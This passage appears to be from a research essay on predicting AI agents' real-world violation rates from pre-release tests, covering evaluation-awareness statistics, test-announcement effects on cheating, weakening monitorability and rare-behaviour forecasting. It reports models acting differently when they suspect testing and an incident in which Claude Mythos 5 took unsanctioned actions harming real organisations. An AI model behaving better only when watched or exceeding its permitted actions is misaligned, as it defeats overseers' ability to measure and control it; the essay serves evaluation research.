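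Several groups have measured how often models suspect they are being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the reasoning of the Claude 4.5 models for this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* repeats a figure that Anthropic reported for a later model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects Anthropic's figures for four more models, based on their internal states. The highest figure comes from a pre-deployment test by the UK AI Security Institute, which published its findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the number.

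| Model | What the figure counts | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reasoning that expresses suspicion or belief | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reasoning that expresses suspicion or belief | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reasoning that expresses suspicion or belief | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considering the possibility | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Awareness connected to a concrete choice | 32% |
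| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Awareness connected to a concrete choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Awareness connected to a concrete choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Awareness connected to a concrete choice | 43% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considering whether a test is under way | 96% |

These figures don't form a single trend, because they count different things in different tests. A model that considers whether it is being tested also doesn't necessarily believe that it is. Even for one model, the share depends heavily on the environment. Haiku 4.5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 11% of transcripts in some of the propensity study's environments and in 96% in another.

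None of these shares shows how suspicion affects the violation rate. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating this effect and found that their data provided no strong evidence either way. cheema complains that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives no estimate of its size or direction. Comparing runs in which the model is suspicious with runs in which it isn't is not enough to measure the effect, because the features that make a setting look artificial may also change behaviour directly. In the Claude 4.5 models, for instance, goal conflict, threats and oversight all shifted the odds of suspicion, though by no more than a factor of two. Part of the apparent effect of goal conflict on violations could therefore be an effect of suspicion.

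The experiment with Fable 5.2 avoids this problem by changing only one line, which announces that the run is a test. The line divided the odds of cheating by about seven. If suspicion had the same effect on an agent that always suspected a test during testing and never in deployment, a measured rate of 1% would correspond to 6.5% in deployment. But an explicit announcement is a crude substitute for suspicion, and Fable may have been suspicious in some of the runs without the announcement.

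An incident at AISI suggests that agents do not always behave better when they suspect a test, so the violation rate measured in testing may not be a lower limit on the rate in deployment. AISI researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with an exact 95% interval from 10% to 36%.

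*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated replications of the incident, the model frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for this. A mistaken belief that it was being tested may therefore have made the violations more likely. That belief doesn't fully explain them, because the model also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

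Importance weights can't correct for evaluation awareness, because they require every kind of deployment setting to have some chance of appearing in the tests, and real use can't appear in a test. An evaluator can vary how realistic the tests are and look for a trend in the violation rate, but extending that trend to real use is extrapolation, so the estimate would depend mostly on the choice of kernel.

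### Comparing the prediction with real use

The remaining check is to compare predicted and observed violation rates after release. Researchers can compute the true rate with a simulator or a benchmark, but a company has to estimate it from a sample of real runs. The company should write down its predictions before looking at those runs.

The predicted violation rate is 0.69%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If the company examines 5,000 deployed runs, it should expect about 35 violations, with a 95% range from 12 to 57.

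The total can fall within the range even when the predictions for ordinary and risky settings are both wrong. The surrogate predicts about 10 violations in the 4,750 ordinary runs and 25 in the 250 risky ones. If the company finds none in the ordinary runs and 50 in the risky ones, the total of 50 is within the range, although the risky runs had twice as many violations as predicted. The comparison should therefore cover groups of settings as well as the total.

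Observed rates also depend on how well the company can detect violations in deployment. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If monitors miss more violations in deployment than in testing, a prediction below the true rate can still match the observed rate.

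Some behaviours are so rare that tests will probably contain none, while deployment, with a thousand times as many runs, will contain several. Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast such behaviours by extrapolating the highest violation probability among the tested queries to larger numbers of queries. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 emails causes a leak with probability 1 in 10^6, and the most dangerous of 1,000 with probability 1 in 10^4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every further tenfold increase in emails, the most dangerous of a million causes a leak 6.5% of the time.

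Forecasting an agent's behavior on a million emails from its behavior on the first thousand assumes that the million are the same kind of email. It also requires estimates of very small probabilities. For a single answer, an evaluator can sometimes compute these from the model's token probabilities, but for a long run with tools she would have to run the agent on the same email tens of thousands of times.
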